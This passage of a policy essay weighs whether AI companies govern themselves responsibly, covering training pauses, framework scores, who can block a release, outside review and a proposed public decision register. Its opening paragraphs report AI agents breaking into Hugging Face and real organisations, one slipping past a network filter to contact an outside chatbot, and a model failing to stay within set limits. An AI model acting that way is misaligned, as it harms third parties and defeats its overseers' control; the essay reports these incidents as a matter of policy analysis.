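There is also evidence that companies will delay their own work for safety. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. The company ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

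Anthropic also slowed down after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

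These decisions count in favour of self-governance. Shelving a flagship model while competing with other developers is expensive, and no law required OpenAI to do it. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview to defenders was also expensive.

But in all of these cases, the companies acted because their models were breaking into computers or might do so, not because the models might help with biological or chemical weapons. A break-in is visible, has an identifiable victim and exposes the company to lawsuits and investigations. Help with a biological weapon might leave no trace until an attack, and most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company. A company may therefore continue despite a disputed biology test, even if it would stop after its agents attacked another firm.

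The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. It released GPT-6.2 Astra publicly about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Safety work may have justified this speed, but outsiders have seen little of the evidence.

A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than restraint. Anthropic's August report describes an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that the company has no plans to release. thezvi suggests that it may be too dangerous to release, or too specialised for general use, in which case withholding it would be an ordinary business decision.

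### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

Knowing how much companies' safety frameworks require helps in judging whether companies follow them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 52%.

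They found that nearly all the frameworks lacked, among other things, a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a stated capability level at which development would pause. Both omissions make a framework easier to follow because they leave the company with fewer specific commitments it could break.

The scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score poorly and still behave well. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which would probably gain points for its risk reports and lose some for dropping the duty to pause.

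### Who inside a company can refuse a release

A developer's written rules depend on people who can enforce them against their own employer. At Anthropic, these are mainly the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

Under version 2.2, the two executives had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before a release, which gave the board a chance to object first. Under the current version, they share it promptly after approving the report. Neither version gives the board a routine vote.

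Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and more than one person can receive the report. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These protections make it more likely that someone will hear about a problem, but no employee below the executives can delay a release. thezvi wants technical staff to have some power to block a release, and wants the board and the Trust to approve every substantial increase in capability.

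OpenAI's directors can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, but customers may already be using it by then. Requiring the board to approve any model near the Critical level in biology would be a modest change, and would make it harder for one executive to act on a mistaken judgement.

### What external review has done so far

Anthropic's policy seldom requires an outside review of a risk report, but the Trust has been able to request one since April 2026. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, although Anthropic corrected an earlier rating and disclosed an eleven-month failure in it. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least request a review of the next report.

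Anthropic's voluntary trial shows that review can be more than a formality. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low. METR had access to non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, so readers could see what effect the criticism had.

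The review concerned automated research, and nobody has published an equivalent review of Anthropic's claims about weapons. The automated research review came out on 8 May, ten weeks after the report. Under Anthropic's current procedure, reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has seen the report. A review on that timetable can improve the next report but comes too late to stop an open-weight release or to keep a dangerous answer from reaching its first users.

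Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the August draft against internal documents and messages. The Next Web reports that the model's review called the section it covered largely faithful but objected that the company had completely redacted an important incident. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise one of the risk ratings. It was useful for Anthropic to publish these criticisms, but a review by the company's own model can't replace an independent one.

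### What a public decision register would add

Companies already publish a lot, but it is scattered across system cards, risk reports and blog posts, and they choose when to publish and what to include. A public decision register would put each decision in a standard form, in a place where the company could not later edit it. Each entry would state:

- the model, the form of release and the date of the decision;
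- the threshold that applied and any change to its wording in the past year;
- who approved the release, and whether anyone with a formal role objected;
- how far the decision relied on what competitors had done or might do;
- what evidence would lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model;
- any later lapse, when it began and who discovered it.

The register should include decisions to delay or cancel a release, since otherwise nobody can tell how often safety rules change a release decision. Companies should file each entry before the release, while they still don't know how it will turn out. Details that could help an attacker would go in a sealed section that only government testers and approved reviewers could read.

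A register would not have revealed the classifier gap, because Anthropic did not know about it. But if the entry had listed every group of users the classifiers were supposed to cover, an auditor could have checked that list and would have been unlikely to overlook 50,000 contractors.

Mandatory disclosure would reduce a company's control over what outsiders learn. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop answering when the questions become uncomfortable. After Anthropic disclosed its cyber incidents, members of Congress asked for more information. Rep. Casar's office then published a follow-up letter listing questions that, in his view, the company had not fully answered. They included which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

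Anthropic's June proposal for federal rules would already require system cards and regular risk reports, so a register would need little new information beyond the reasons for a decision, recorded at the time. Companies might respond by writing less down or by discouraging formal objections. An independent body could limit this by interviewing some of the people involved in a few decisions each year.

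### What would vindicate or discredit self-governance

A few more years without an attack would prove little, because major biological attacks were already very rare. Decisions in which a company's rules conflict with its commercial interest are better evidence.

| Test | Would support self-governance | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model may have reached Critical or CB-2 while a rival is close behind | The company delays or narrows the release until its protections are ready | It releases the model and cites the rival |
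| A threshold turns out to be badly worded | The company follows the old wording until outsiders have reviewed the new one | It changes the wording shortly before a release that the old wording would have restricted |
| A safeguard stops working | The company finds the fault within days and reports it | An outsider finds it, or the company reports it long afterwards |
| Outside reviewers reject a safety argument | The company holds back the release until it has answered them | It publishes the criticism and goes ahead |
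| A competitor weakens its protections | Other companies keep theirs and press for common rules | They weaken theirs too |

A few cases in which following its rules would hurt a company's business could help an observer judge whether the company is committed to them. Suppose a committed company would follow its rules in 90% of such cases and an opportunistic one in 30%. An observer who initially thought both kinds equally likely would be about 96% confident that the company was committed after seeing it follow its rules in three such cases. If it broke them in the first case, that confidence would fall from 50% to about 12%. An observer learns very little from ordinary launches, because both kinds of company almost always follow their rules when doing so is easy.

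No published case yet meets the first test in the table. OpenAI still rates GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology, and Anthropic says its models have not crossed CB-2. The first company that cannot rule out the higher level will have to decide in public whether to follow its own rules, probably with a competitor a few weeks behind. Legislators should not wait for that decision before writing a law, because if the company breaks those rules to release an open-weight model, nobody can undo the release.
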